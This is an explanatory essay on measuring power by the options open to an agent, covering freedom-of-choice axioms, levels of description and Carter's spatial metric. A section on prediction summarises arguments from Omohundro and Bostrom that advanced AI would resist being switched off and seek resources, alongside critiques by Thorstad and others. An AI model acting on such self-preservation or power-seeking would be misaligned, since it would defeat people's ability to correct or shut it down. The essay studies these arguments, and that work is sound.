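# Measuring power by the options available to an agent

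## What it means to measure power by options

An agent, meaning anything that acts on purpose (a person, a firm, an AI system), has power to the extent that it can bring about outcomes. Somebody with savings, a passport and a driving licence can bring about more than somebody with none of these. One natural way to make that comparison exact is to list what each of them could do and see whose list is longer. Economists have studied versions of this comparison since at least the early 1980s, mostly under the name of freedom of choice. Philosophers came to it by asking what freedom is, and researchers who worry about advanced AI came to it by asking what such systems will try to get. The comparison is hard to carry out because the meaning of "power" leaves mostly open what belongs on the list.

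### Power to and power over

In *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, Gilabert defines an agent's power with respect to an outcome as the extent to which the agent can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. This definition suits an option measure best. It covers power over things as well as people, so a farmer who can flood a field has power. It also allows for degrees, since two people may both be able to achieve something while one is more likely to succeed. Philosophers call this "power to", an idea with a long history. Hobbes described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the English word "power" comes from verbs meaning "to be able".

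In everyday political talk, "power" more often means power over other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) gives the two classic definitions. Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance". Robert Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do.

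An agent can have power over others without disempowering them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Gaining "power to", the ability to do things, is even less closely tied to disempowering others. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and so can do more, while the patients gain health and can also do more.

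Some theorists, including Amy Allen and Steven Lukes in his later work, treat "power over" as one kind of "power to", namely the capacity to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two concepts are fundamentally different. The first view is convenient for counting options, because a coach's list can include "have the team run laps" alongside "buy new shoes". But that list won't show whether the players were glad to run, or which options they lost.

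"Power to" may also be less individual than it looks, since almost everything a person can do depends on what other people do. Peter Morriss, who wrote the standard philosophical treatment of power as ability, accepts this dependence but denies that it changes the concept. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, he calls it a substantive point about how people live. That seems right, but anyone measuring power still has to account for the dependence. If a shopkeeper can sell bread only while customers want it, then whether "sell bread" belongs on the shopkeeper's list of options depends on the customers.

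### Options, outcomes and lotteries

Suppose Marta has a job interview in the next town. She can take the train, drive, or stay at home. Each is an option, something she can do if she chooses to, and the three together are her option set. Economists call this an "opportunity set" or "menu". Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy describe it as the set of all options open to a person, such as bundles of goods, political candidates or lawful activities.

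Three outcomes matter here: Marta arrives on time, arrives late, or never arrives. Her choice affects which one happens but doesn't always determine it. Suppose the train gives her a 90% chance of being on time and a 10% chance of being late, the car gives her 75% and 25%, and staying at home makes her absent for certain. Each option gives a probability distribution over the outcomes, called a lottery, so choosing an option amounts to choosing a lottery. This uncertainty mostly disappears when the options are an economist's bundles of goods, because a shopper who picks a bundle gets it.

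Lotteries allow a more exact definition of power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines power as the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, so an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He also lets agents choose strategies, which are plans covering every later choice. For example, "Go to the station, and take a taxi if the train is cancelled" is a strategy with its own lottery.

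If Marta's car breaks down, she loses one option in three, and with it the lottery of 75% on time and 25% late. She cannot recreate that lottery by choosing randomly between the train and staying home, because any chance of staying home adds a chance of not turning up at all. Her power has therefore shrunk in Tarsney's sense. But if she wants the job, she has lost nothing, because she was going to take the train anyway. If the train had failed instead, she would also have lost one option in three, but her best chance of being on time would have dropped from 90% to 75%. Someone who counts options without knowing what Marta wants cannot distinguish the two losses, and whether that is a defect depends on what the count is for.

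The word "can" needs more care here than it usually gets. The most common test counts a person as able to do something if she would do it were she to try. Huseynli, in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, reports the standard objection, which goes back to Keith Lehrer. Someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets would get one from the bowl if she chose to, so she passes the test, yet she cannot bring herself to choose it. David Lewis sketched an alternative in which a person is able to act when no robust obstacle stands in the way, meaning one that would remain if things were slightly different. If Marta has a licence but is terrified of motorways, the first test includes driving in her option set, while Lewis's may leave it out. A counting method applied afterwards cannot restore an option that the test has left out.

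### Why so much of the theory is about freedom

Most formal work on comparing option sets is about freedom. In the usual method, as Gravel and colleagues describe it, the theorist takes the relation "offers at least as much freedom as" between two option sets, states as axioms the properties it ought to have, and works out which rankings satisfy them. Ordinary people seem to judge option sets in a similar way. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare option sets as spectators in a policy setting. A large majority gave rankings that depended on the size of the sets, although the rules they seemed to follow varied a good deal.

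Freedom and power are similar enough for this work to carry over, but they are not the same, and Morriss explains the difference most clearly. He argues that ability is a relation between an agent and an act, while freedom is a relation between an agent, an act, and whatever might prevent the act. Huseynli, who builds on this, imagines a woman who cannot climb Mount Everest because she is afraid of heights, because she has no legs, or because somebody is holding her back. She is equally unable in every case, but many political philosophers would call her unfree only in the last, because there another person causes the inability. On this view, a driver blocked by a picket line loses freedom, but a driver blocked by a landslide loses only the ability to make the journey.

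For some philosophers, a measure of freedom would also be a measure of power. John Dewey held that liberty is "effective power to do specific things", and Huseynli counts Amartya Sen and G. A. Cohen among those who treat freedom as ability. Ian Carter draws a different distinction. According to *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, he thinks the economists' rankings measure freedom of choice, which need not be freedom.

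Someone measuring power can avoid most of this dispute. The landslide and the picket line both remove the road from the option set, and for power it doesn't matter which one did. The economists' rankings also start from a given set of options, whatever closed off the missing ones, so the same mathematics can be used for freedom or power. But the axioms need to be checked again for power. Ferreira and colleagues found that an overwhelming majority of their participants valued freedom for its own sake. An axiom based on the value of having a choice at all does not automatically hold for power, which concerns what the agent can get done.

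### What a measure is for

One use is to compare people's opportunities. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, looks for practical ways to measure the opportunity side of freedom and the extent of people's capabilities, which are roughly what they are in a position to do and be. Two households with equal incomes may have very different options if only one is near a hospital and a railway line. The person making the comparison usually knows something about what people want, or is willing to judge which options are worth having, and can include that in the measure.

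The other use is prediction, where such knowledge may be missing. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies whatever goals their designers gave them. His talk on the subject, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), uses the example of a chess-playing robot. Even if nobody designed it to want survival or wealth, a capable robot has a reason, by its own standards, to prevent itself from being switched off, because a robot that is switched off plays no more chess. It also has a reason to acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

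Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis about convergent instrumental goals. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants for the sake of something else, and it is convergent if it would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He offered the thesis as a way to make predictions about an agent when we know almost nothing about its final goals. He cautioned that it predicts the kinds of things an agent will pursue but not its particular actions, because a very intelligent agent might pursue resources in a way no human has thought of.

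Much of that list looks like power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the connection through his working definition of power as, roughly, whatever is useful to many kinds of agents, with many kinds of objectives, in their environment. Bales adopts the same definition and gives money as the clearest example. He adds that this is power to do things, so gaining it does not in itself give an AI system power over anyone. Whether people lose out depends on how the system acquires its power and how it uses it. Stealing a factory deprives the owner, while inventing a better way to mine might leave everybody with more metal.

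If power is defined as whatever helps agents reach their goals, the thesis that power is useful for reaching goals risks becoming true by definition. Dmitri Gallow has made a similar complaint, which Tarsney quotes and takes seriously. Tarsney requires that a measure meant for making predictions without knowing an agent's goals must not depend on those goals. Counting options is attractive for this purpose because one can list what an agent is able to do without knowing what it wants. One can then investigate whether having more options makes most goals easier to reach, and Turner and colleagues built their formal measure, POWER, partly to do this. Tarsney's answer is a qualified yes, with the warning that some pairs of positions can't be ranked without knowing something about the agent's goals.

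Even a perfect measure of power would not show whether an agent will pursue what is useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. Goal Realization holds that certain things would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a good objection to inferring behaviour directly from a measure of power, but not to the measure itself, which concerns only Goal Realization. An observer can learn from a large option set what an agent could do, but needs further premises about how single-minded the agent is to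 predict what it will do.

### What to settle before counting

Gilabert ends his paper with fifteen questions to ask about any case of power, starting with who holds it and over what. Five decisions matter most when measuring power by options, and two people who make them differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same agent even if both count correctly.

A measure of power by options must first specify whose options it counts. A single worker bargaining over a contract can do little except accept or leave, but her union can close the plant by striking. Adding up what each member could do alone would miss the strike, because it requires them to act together.

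How much power an agent has also depends on the period considered. A medical student may have fewer options this week than a waiter with the evening off, but far more over ten years, so "the student is more powerful" is neither true nor false without dates. Gilabert suggests attaching dates to claims about power, so that an agent has power at one time with respect to an outcome at the same time or later.

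The resistance in Weber's definition of power matters even in a study of "power to". Two players may each be able to win a game, but they cannot both win it. If "win" is listed as an option for each player, the two lists include outcomes that cannot occur together. Anyone measuring power by options therefore has to specify whether an option counts if it works only when others don't interfere, or whether it must work even against their best efforts.

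The last two decisions, the level of description and the weights, are hard to separate, as Marta's journey shows. In the coarse description, she had three options, and losing either the car or the train removed a third of them. But suppose the train has 40 free seats and each seat counts as an option. She now has 42 options, though only the description has changed. Losing the car leaves her with 41, about 98% of the total, and losing the train leaves her with two, about 5%. Weights can bring the total back to three if each seat counts for one fortieth and the car and the sofa for one each. But that weighting reflects a judgement that where Marta sits hardly matters, rather than a fact about the train. The judgement is safe enough for a job candidate, but much less so for an agent whose goals nobody knows.

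## Deciding what counts as one option

Ana can reach two cities, each by ten routes. Ben can reach five cities, each by two routes. The simplest way to compare them is the counting rule, which ranks one option set above another if and only if the first has more members. Ben ranks higher if each city counts as one option (five to two), but Ana ranks higher if each route does (twenty to ten). Both counts are correct. They differ only in the level of description, meaning how finely the person counting distinguishes options.

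Dividing the options even more finely can reverse the order again. If each of Ana's routes has three departures a day and each of Ben's has twelve, she has 60 departures to choose from and he has 120.

A finer description reverses a ranking when it splits the trailing agent's options so much more than the leader's that it outweighs the original gap. Ben has five cities to Ana's two, so she overtakes him on routes only if her cities average more than 2.5 times as many routes as his. They average five times as many, with ten routes per city compared with two for his. If her cities had four routes each, she would have eight routes to Ben's ten, and he would lead in both cities and routes.

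Somebody who wants a particular answer can also get it by describing one person's options more specifically than another's. Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who pointed out that one can make any set of liberties as numerous as any other by listing its members more specifically. For example, counting Ben's journeys by departure and Ana's by city gives him 120 options and her 2.

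The obvious safeguard is to describe both agents' options at the same level of detail, and Schmidt (2013), in *Freedom and its Distribution*, requires at least that. He compares a choice between a red and a yellow gummy bear with a choice between a small and a large packet of them. Each set has two members, but it would be odd to say they offer equal freedom. Schmidt adds that even if we tell options apart in the same way for both agents, some rankings depend on which way we choose, as the ranking of Ana and Ben does.

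### Dividing an act without end

Isaiah Berlin thought that a person's freedom depends partly on how many possibilities are open to her, but that any way of counting them could only be impressionistic, because "possibilities of action are not discrete entities like apples". One reason is that any option can be divided into more specific ones. Taking a particular train can be divided into taking it in one seat or another, and boarding it can be divided into boarding at this second or the next.

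Counting options at every level of detail doesn't work either, because it counts the same thing twice. In Garnett's darts example, anyone who hits the bull's eye also hits the board, so the two shouldn't be listed as separate options. That means picking one level. The finest level has the advantage of leaving nothing out, but an option at that level is a complete description of a possible movement, down to the path of every particle, and there may be infinitely many of those. Huseynli worries that everybody's overall freedom would then be the same, namely indefinite.

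An example from Schmidt suggests measuring options by volume instead of counting them. One prisoner spends the day in a cell of 8 cubic metres and another in a cell of 16. The second prisoner plainly has more room, but counting the points in each cell does not show this, because both contain infinitely many.

In *A measure of freedom*, Carter (1999) builds his measure on this idea and identifies actions by where and when they happen. The measurer divides space and time into regions of equal size and works out which regions the agent's body and the things she uses could occupy. Whether she can unlock a door, for instance, depends on where her hand and the key could be. Someone else can remove the option by tying her hands or stealing the key. The two cells score 8 and 16 on a grid of one-metre cubes, and 64 and 128 on a grid of half-metre cubes.

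Carter says only that the units should be smaller than any movement the measurer is interested in. Huseynli illustrates this with a museum that opens only on weekdays. If the unit is a day, a visitor is free to go on five days out of seven, or 0.71. If the museum also shuts for lunch and the measurer cares about that, the unit should be an hour. With an eight-hour day and a one-hour lunch closure, the visitor is free to go for 35 hours out of 56, or 0.63.

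Equal units make a comparison harder to rig, but someone can still rig it by choosing the size of the unit. Suppose a town is divided into square districts a kilometre across, and each district into square plots a hundred metres across. Ana may enter ten plots in each of two districts, and Ben may enter two plots in each of five. If a square counts as open to a person who can enter any part of it, Ben leads by five to two on a kilometre grid, but Ana leads by twenty to ten on a hundred-metre grid. Dividing the plots further keeps Ana's lead at two to one, because the count is then proportional to the area each person can enter, which is 20 hectares for Ana and 10 for Ben.

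This partly answers Garnett's complaint. Carter says that smaller units come closer to what people commonly mean by the extent of movement open to someone. Garnett replies that if the common notion is incoherent, there is nothing to come closer to. But when we measure room to move about in, the counts approach an area or a volume as the units shrink. It is much less clear what a count of whole courses of action would approach.

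Garnett would instead count options at the finest level of detail the agent can control. No human can move an arm along a path specified particle by particle, so those movements are not options for any human. A surgeon with steady hands has more options than someone with a tremor. The same applies to time. Garnett can be in Hyde Park at exactly 9:07 and 32.004 seconds, but only as part of a plan that keeps him there for about three seconds, the time it takes to leap through the gate and out again.

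This suits a measure of power well, since the aim is to measure what an agent can control. But the measurer still has to choose a unit. Huseynli points out that Usain Bolt might cross the park in two seconds. To compare the two men, the measurer needs to use the same unit for both, and it has to be small enough to show the difference between them.

Huseynli thinks it is hardly possible to distort a comparison by manipulating the units. He compares Jones, a prisoner in a straitjacket who can move only his thumb, with Smith, who can do everything a healthy person can except move his broken thumb. Taking the whole galaxy as the unit would make them count as equally free, but nobody has a reason to use that unit. He is right about Smith and Jones, whose options differ so much that no sensible unit could hide it. But Ana's and Ben's options differ less, and a sensible unit such as a kilometre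 can distort the comparison between them.

### One act or several

G. E. M. Anscombe imagined a man who moves his arm up and down, and in doing so operates a pump, refills a house's water supply, and poisons the people who live there. She asked whether he performs four actions or one.

Alvin Goldman would count four acts. On his theory, an act is an agent's having a property at a time, such as the property of moving an arm, and different properties make different acts. Donald Davidson would count one, because he held that every act is a bodily movement and that "operating the pump" and "poisoning the inhabitants" are further descriptions of the same movement. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote 2021) gives the example of a driver who signals a turn by extending an arm out of the window. Goldman would count two acts here, and Davidson would count one act with two descriptions.

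The dispute matters for counting options because one movement can be described in endless ways. Schmidt notes that if properties such as being a metre away from a computer can distinguish acts, there is no limit to the number of acts. Carter therefore follows Davidson. However the man's movement is described, his arm passes through the same regions of space and time, so it counts as one option on the grid.

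Garnett argues against this view with the example of a locked cell. The door has a combination lock whose code, 7-3-5-1-9-2-8, the prisoner doesn't know. Nothing stops her from pressing those keys in that order. If pressing them and opening the door are one act, then she is free to open the door, and her captors have failed to imprison her. Garnett considers this absurd.

Huseynli replies that the absurdity disappears once the measure includes probabilities. With seven digits and one attempt, the prisoner's chance of guessing the code is one in ten million, so she has that probability of being free to leave, and almost certainly isn't. If power is the ability to influence the probabilities of outcomes, as Tarsney defines it, this reply seems right to me. But it concedes more than Huseynli admits. If a guard whispers the code to her, her fingers can make exactly the same movements as before,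 yet her chance of getting out rises from one in ten million to nearly one. Even if Davidson is right about what an act is, a count of available movements will miss this gain.

Garnett also argues that different descriptions of an act pick out different options, even if they pick out the same act. A footballer whose team is 4–0 down in the last minute may be free to score a goal without being free to win the match. If these were the same freedom, nobody could have one without the other. Carter partly agrees. He treats scoring and relieving the fans as relevantly different because scoring causes the relief. He doesn't treat scoring and winning as relevantly different, because the rules of the game make one count as the other.

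If each new description did add an option, an agent would again have infinitely many. Garnett tries to avoid this by counting only what the agent knows how to do. A striker may happen to score just as an asteroid hits Alpha Centauri, but he doesn't know how to time a shot that way, so "score as the asteroid hits" is not one of his options. Huseynli objects that the striker might do it by luck, and would then have done something that, on Garnett's account, he was not free to do. That is awkward for a theory of freedom but not for a theory of power, because an agent can't bring about a fluke at will.

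A worse problem is that the filter admits too many descriptions. A striker who knows how to score also knows how to score while seven is a prime number, while eleven is, and so on for every prime. Excluding these descriptions requires some principle other than the agent's ignorance, and Carter's grid excludes them immediately.

### How far an act's effects reach

If acts are bodily movements, someone with a finger on the trigger of a loaded gun has the same options as someone with a finger on the trigger of a toy. Carter doesn't want that result, so, as Cote explains, he weights each movement in proportion to how much space and time its foreseeable effects take up. Suppose you can start an avalanche by clapping your hands and I can't. If a clap fills one unit of space-time and the avalanche fills 10,000, your clap scores 10,001 and mine scores 1.

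When two options share effects, Carter counts the shared effects once. A gunman who could shoot a victim with either hand has two movements available, but both would send the bullet along the same path and cause the same death. If each hand movement fills one unit and the shared effects fill 50, the pair comes to 52 units, not the 102 that counting the shared effects twice would give.

An action's effects also lead to further effects. In Garnett's example, somebody pulls a trigger, fires a bullet, kills the Archduke and starts a world war. Without a cutoff, every option would include an endless series of effects. Carter counts only the effects that the best-informed person could foresee when the agent has the option, and discounts each one by its probability. Matthew Kramer, who shares much of Carter's approach, includes any effect to which we can confidently assign a probability.

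Garnett finds Carter's limit ad hoc, because it treats ignorance of consequences as restricting freedom when Carter does not treat other kinds of ignorance that way. Huseynli largely concedes that the limit is a practical device, but defends it with the political philosopher Hillel Steiner's remark that a doctor will call a patient healthy even though the patient might have a disease unknown to medicine.

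When measuring power, there is good reason to distinguish options only by the consequences the agent herself can foresee. A hiker who doesn't know that a clap will set off an avalanche cannot bury the valley on purpose, even if an avalanche expert would know. But if she could ask the expert this afternoon, then burying the valley on purpose by this evening is one of her options.

Weighing effects by their physical size produces some strange comparisons. An avalanche in an empty valley counts for far more than a vaccine in somebody's arm, since it fills more space. Carter accepts this because he wants to measure how much freedom people have separately from the value of what they are free to do, and physical size lets him do so.

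### Acts that go together

A list of single acts doesn't show which of them an agent can combine. Schmidt considers a woman who can have a child or pursue a career, but not both, and another who can do either or both. Each has two single acts available, but the first woman has two possible combinations and the second has three.

He also gives an abstract version with two days. An agent can do *a*, *b* or *c* today and *d*, *e* or *f* tomorrow. In the first situation, today's choice fixes tomorrow's, so *a* leads only to *d*, *b* only to *e*, and *c* only to *f*. In the second, the agent can follow any of today's acts with any of tomorrow's. Counting single acts gives six in both situations. Counting the sets of acts the agent could carry out together, which philosophers call compossible acts, gives three in the first situation and nine in the second.

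In the interview *Grounding Equal Freedom*, Carter and Costella (2021) discuss how far Carter's view differs from a simple counting procedure. Carter says he favours adding up "expected sets of conjunctively unprevented options", meaning sets of acts that nobody would stop the agent from doing together, discounted by probability.

This does make the size of a difference depend heavily on the grid. The two cells have 8 and 16 one-metre regions. If each prisoner can get anywhere in the cell between one period and the next, the larger cell offers twice as many possibilities with one period, four times as many with two (256 against 64), and eight times as many with three (4,096 against 512). The larger cell always offers more, but the ratio depends on how many periods the measurer divides the day into.

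Kramer found another difficulty, which Schmidt restates using the example of a cyclist who can ride to a swimming pool by one route and swim there. If she gains either a second route to the same pool or a route to a leisure centre where she can play laser quest, she has two sets of compossible acts. A near-duplicate way of getting to the pool therefore counts as much as a new outing. Carter had hoped that a physical measure would register variety by itself, since similar options are often just different ways of doing the same thing, but counting whole sets partly prevents this.

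### Free acts as a share of all acts

So far only the acts open to an agent have counted. Steiner proposed that a measure of freedom should also take in the acts that other people prevent. His ratio is

F / (F + U)

where F is the number of acts nobody prevents the agent from doing and U is the number that somebody does prevent. Huseynli explains the appeal with two people called Blue and Red. Each has 5,000 free acts, but other people also prevent Red from doing 1,000 more. A plain count ties them. Steiner's ratio gives Blue 1 and Red 5,000/6,000, or about 0.83.

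The ratio depends on how large a territory the measurer considers. Suppose Pavia offers 10,000 possible acts, and other people prevent White from doing 5,000 of them and Black from doing 9,980. White scores 0.5 and Black 0.002, so White's score is 250 times Black's. If the territory is widened to Lombardy, with 100,000 possible acts and the same number prevented, White scores 0.95 and Black 0.9002. White's score is still higher, but only by about 6%. When the territory is fixed and every act in it is either free or prevented, F + U is the same for everyone, so the ratio ranks people exactly as F does. Carter and Steiner themselves call the choice between the two a matter of presentation.

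The ratio is a poor measure of power. In Huseynli's version, F includes everything that nobody prevents, even acts the agent is unable to do, such as flying to another star. If F includes only real abilities, the ratio still measures freedom from interference rather than how much the agent can do. A villager with ten options and no interference scores 1. A city dweller with 5,000 options, and 5,000 more that other people block, scores 0.5, despite having five hundred times as many options as the villager.

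Garnett says technology has a similar effect. The invention of nuclear power gave people a new way to generate electricity, but it also created something new that others stop them from doing, which is building reactors in their back gardens. He recommends dropping U and using F alone. If inability of any kind counts as unfreedom, U is infinite for everyone and can't be used to compare people.

The ratio of free acts to all acts, free and prevented, still depends on how finely the acts are described. Splitting every act into ten leaves the ratio unchanged, but splitting free and prevented acts unevenly changes it. For example, an agent with five of each scores 0.5. If each free act divides into four and the prevented ones stay whole, the same agent scores 20/25, or 0.8.

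### Whether a metric can do without values

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that any choice of unit is value-neutral. In *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003), he agrees with Carter that opportunity has a value beyond that of the particular things it lets people do, and he infers that a measure of it should be value-neutral. But he holds that every metric of action depends on some evaluative perspective. In the case of Ana and Ben, somebody who counts cities has already decided that where people end up matters more than how they get there. Carter describes Sugden's argument as a paradox, because it implies that opportunity is worth measuring but that nobody can measure it.

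In his interview with Costella, Carter replies by separating three ideas that the word "neutral" can cover. A concept is value-free if its definition contains no ethically evaluative terms. "The number of cities Ben can reach" is value-free, but "the number of cities worth visiting" is not. A concept is value-neutral between certain ethical positions if it doesn't imply that one of them is better than the others, so value-neutrality is a matter of degree. A concept is value-independent if one can justify its definition without appealing to ethics.

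Carter thinks Sugden has shown, at most, that no metric of action is value-independent. He accepts this and allows that the reasons for focusing on the physical side of action may be ethical. But he needs only a value-free metric, and his grid of regions is one.

I think the reply is right that, despite Sugden's argument, people can define a measure in plain physical terms and all get the same number when they apply it. But cities, routes and departures are all value-free units, and they give conflicting results for Ana and Ben, so choosing which unit to use still raises Sugden's evaluative question. This is most troublesome when the agent's goals are unknown, because the units will reflect distinctions that matter to the measurer, and the agent may care about quite different ones.

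### Checking a ranking at several levels

The measurer can at least choose a level of detail that suits the purpose. If Ana and Ben are looking for work and every city has its own employers, cities are the natural unit. If they are delivering something to one particular city, the other cities hardly matter, so it makes more sense to count the routes to that city.

Sometimes the purpose of a measure shows how two ways of counting options are related. The job-seekers care about cities, and routes matter to them because they keep cities within reach. Suppose they expect strikes, and each route closes independently with a probability of 50%. Ana can then reach a given city with a probability of 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, about 99.9%, and Ben with a probability of 1 − 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 75%. On average, she can reach 2.0 cities and he can reach 3.75. If each route closes with a probability of 90%,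 their chances of reaching a given city fall to 65% and 19%, and the averages fall to 1.3 cities for Ana and 0.95 for Ben.

After choosing a level of detail, the measurer should repeat the count at a coarser level and a finer one, using the same levels for both agents, and report whether the ranking changes.

| Level of description | Ana | Ben | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2 | 5 | Ben |
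| Routes | 20 | 10 | Ana |
| Departures | 60 | 120 | Ben |

Ben has more destinations and departures, but Ana has more routes, so an honest report would give all three results without naming an overall winner. A ranking that holds at three levels could still flip at a fourth, but a large lead makes this less likely. If Ben could reach 500 cities and Ana only two, she would need more than 250 times as many routes per city to overtake him.

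Suppose that, at the finest level the measurer will use, Ben can do everything Ana can do and something more. Then counting options at a coarser level can never rank Ana above Ben. A coarser description groups fine options together, as "go to Paris" groups all the routes to Paris, and an agent has a coarse option if she has at least one of the fine options in its group. Since Ben has every fine option Ana has, he also has every coarse option she has, and so at least as many in total.

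If Ben can take every route Ana can, plus an extra one to a city they can both reach, he leads when we count routes, but they tie when we count cities. Ana can't get ahead however we group the options. The argument also works for infinite sets. A prisoner who can stand everywhere another can, and in other places too, has more room even though both have infinitely many points to stand on.

The containment has to hold at the fine level. If Ana can reach only Paris, and Ben can reach Paris and Rome, his cities include hers. But if Ana has ten routes to Paris and Ben has one route to each city, she has ten routes and he has two.

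Containment also explains why Marta's two possible losses, the car or the train, looked equal at one level of description and very unequal at the other. Either loss leaves her with only some of the options she had before, so her count falls whether or not each train seat counts as an option. But neither remaining set contains the other, so how the two losses compare depends on the level of description.

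## Counting the options in a single choice

Once the measurer has settled the level of description, the counting rule is easy to apply. There is also a better reason to use it. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) set out three conditions that a ranking of option sets by freedom of choice might satisfy, and proved that only the counting rule satisfies all three. The theorem covers a single choice from a finite list, where the agent picks one option and gets it.

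### Three axioms and a proof

A ≽ B means that option set A offers at least as much freedom as option set B, A ≻ B means that A offers more, and A ~ B means that they offer the same. A ∪ {x} is the set A with option x added. The ranking must be transitive, so if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. It must also rank every set as equal to itself. Pattanaik and Xu add three axioms.

- No choice: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. Two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
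- Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x} for any two different options x and y. Having two options is better than having only one of them.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}, for any x that is in neither A nor B. Adding the same new option to both sets, or taking it away again, leaves their ranking unchanged.

The theorem states that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if

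A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|,

where |A| is the number of options in A.

Comparing {train, car} with {ferry, bicycle} shows how the proof works. By the no-choice axiom, {train} ~ {ferry}. Independence lets us add the car to both, so {train, car} ~ {ferry, car}. The no-choice axiom also gives {car} ~ {bicycle}, and adding the ferry to both gives {ferry, car} ~ {ferry, bicycle}. By transitivity, {train, car} ~ {ferry, bicycle}, although the two sets share no options.

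The same method works for larger sets. Suppose all sets of n options tie with one another, and let A and B have n + 1 options each. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of n options, which tie, and putting it back preserves the tie. If they share nothing, we remove some option a from A and some option b from B. The remaining sets tie, and they still tie after we add a to both. So A ties with the set formed by replacing b with a in B. That set and B share all their other options, so they tie by the first case. Hence A ~ B. Sets of one option tie by the no-choice axiom, so sets of two tie, then sets of three, and so on.

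For sets of unequal size, the argument starts from {x, y} ≻ {x}. By independence, adding the same further options to both sets preserves this ranking, so adding a new option to any set makes it better. If A has more options than B, some subset of A has exactly as many options as B and ties with it. A contains that subset and at least one more option, so A ≻ B.

None of the axioms requires that every two sets be comparable. As Foster points out, that follows from combining them.

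Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle" in their abstract, and van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they saw the theorem as a sort of impossibility result. Each axiom looks plausible on its own, but together they lead to a rule too crude to accept. At least one axiom must therefore be rejected, and Pattanaik and Xu thought it should be independence.

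### What each axiom contributes

Foster restates the theorem in terms of sums, which makes it much less surprising. Independence means, roughly, that an option contributes the same amount whatever else is in the set. Strict monotonicity makes each contribution positive, and the no-choice axiom makes them all equal. Ranking sets by their totals is therefore the same as ranking them by the number of options they contain.

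Strict monotonicity seems easy to criticize, since a worthless extra option may not increase anyone's freedom. Foster therefore replaces it with the weaker condition that a second option never reduces freedom. This weaker condition allows only one more ranking, the trivial one that treats all option sets as equal.

Weakening independence makes more difference. Foster accepts that adding the same option to two sets shouldn't reverse their ranking, but he objects to the other half of the axiom, which says that removing a shared option shouldn't change the ranking. Suppose one graduate has two poor job offers and another has one. The first may have slightly more freedom. If both then receive the same excellent offer, the difference may disappear. Independence rules this out, because it implies that if the graduates are equally free with the excellent offer, they were equally free without it.

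Foster keeps the half about adding, the weaker form of monotonicity, and the no-choice axiom. The rankings that satisfy these are the capped counts, which stop rising after k options:

|A|<sub>k</sub> = |A| if |A| ≤ k, and k otherwise.

With k = 3, sets of one, two, three, four and a hundred options score 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. With k = 1, every set scores 1, which is the trivial ranking. If k equals the number of all possible options, the cap never applies, so the score is the ordinary count.

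Capping the count makes some sense when measuring freedom, since a shopper choosing among thirty toothpastes may be no freer in any sense that matters than one choosing among twenty. A cap suits power much less well because, however high the cap, a village shop that reached it would score the same as a multinational company.

All of these variations keep the no-choice axiom, and all of them give either some kind of count or no meaningful ranking. Foster concludes that this axiom is the main source of the result. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) drops it and keeps strict monotonicity and independence. One can then assign each option any positive importance weight and rank sets by their total weight, and every such ranking satisfies the two remaining axioms. If x has a weight of 5, and y, z and w have a weight of 1 each, then {x} ranks above {y, z, w} because its total weight is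 5 rather than 3.

These weighted rankings all agree that A is at least as good as B only when A contains every option in B. If B has an option that A lacks, a large enough weight on that option puts B ahead. So without the no-choice axiom, the other two axioms guarantee only that a set ranks above any smaller set it contains. This is also the comparison that moving to a coarser level of description could not reverse.

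### The case for counting

A measurer who knows only the names of the options has no reason to rank {x} above {y}, or {y} above {x}. If the measurer treats them as equal, as the no-choice axiom requires, Foster's results allow only the count, its capped versions and the trivial ranking. Foster accepts that counting ignores other things that matter to freedom, but he thinks this criticism has little force if we have no information about those things.

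Some people also want a ranking that doesn't depend on judgements of worth. Garnett describes a standard distinction between the specific value of a liberty, such as the liberty to practise a religion or cross the street, and the non-specific value it has simply as a liberty. Counting is a natural first attempt at measuring non-specific value, because every liberty counts once, whatever it is a liberty to do.

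There is also a statistical argument for counting options. If the value of each option to the agent is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, the best of three options is worth 0.75 on average and the best of five about 0.83. So if we know only how many options each of two agents has, the better guess is that the one with more options can do better for itself.

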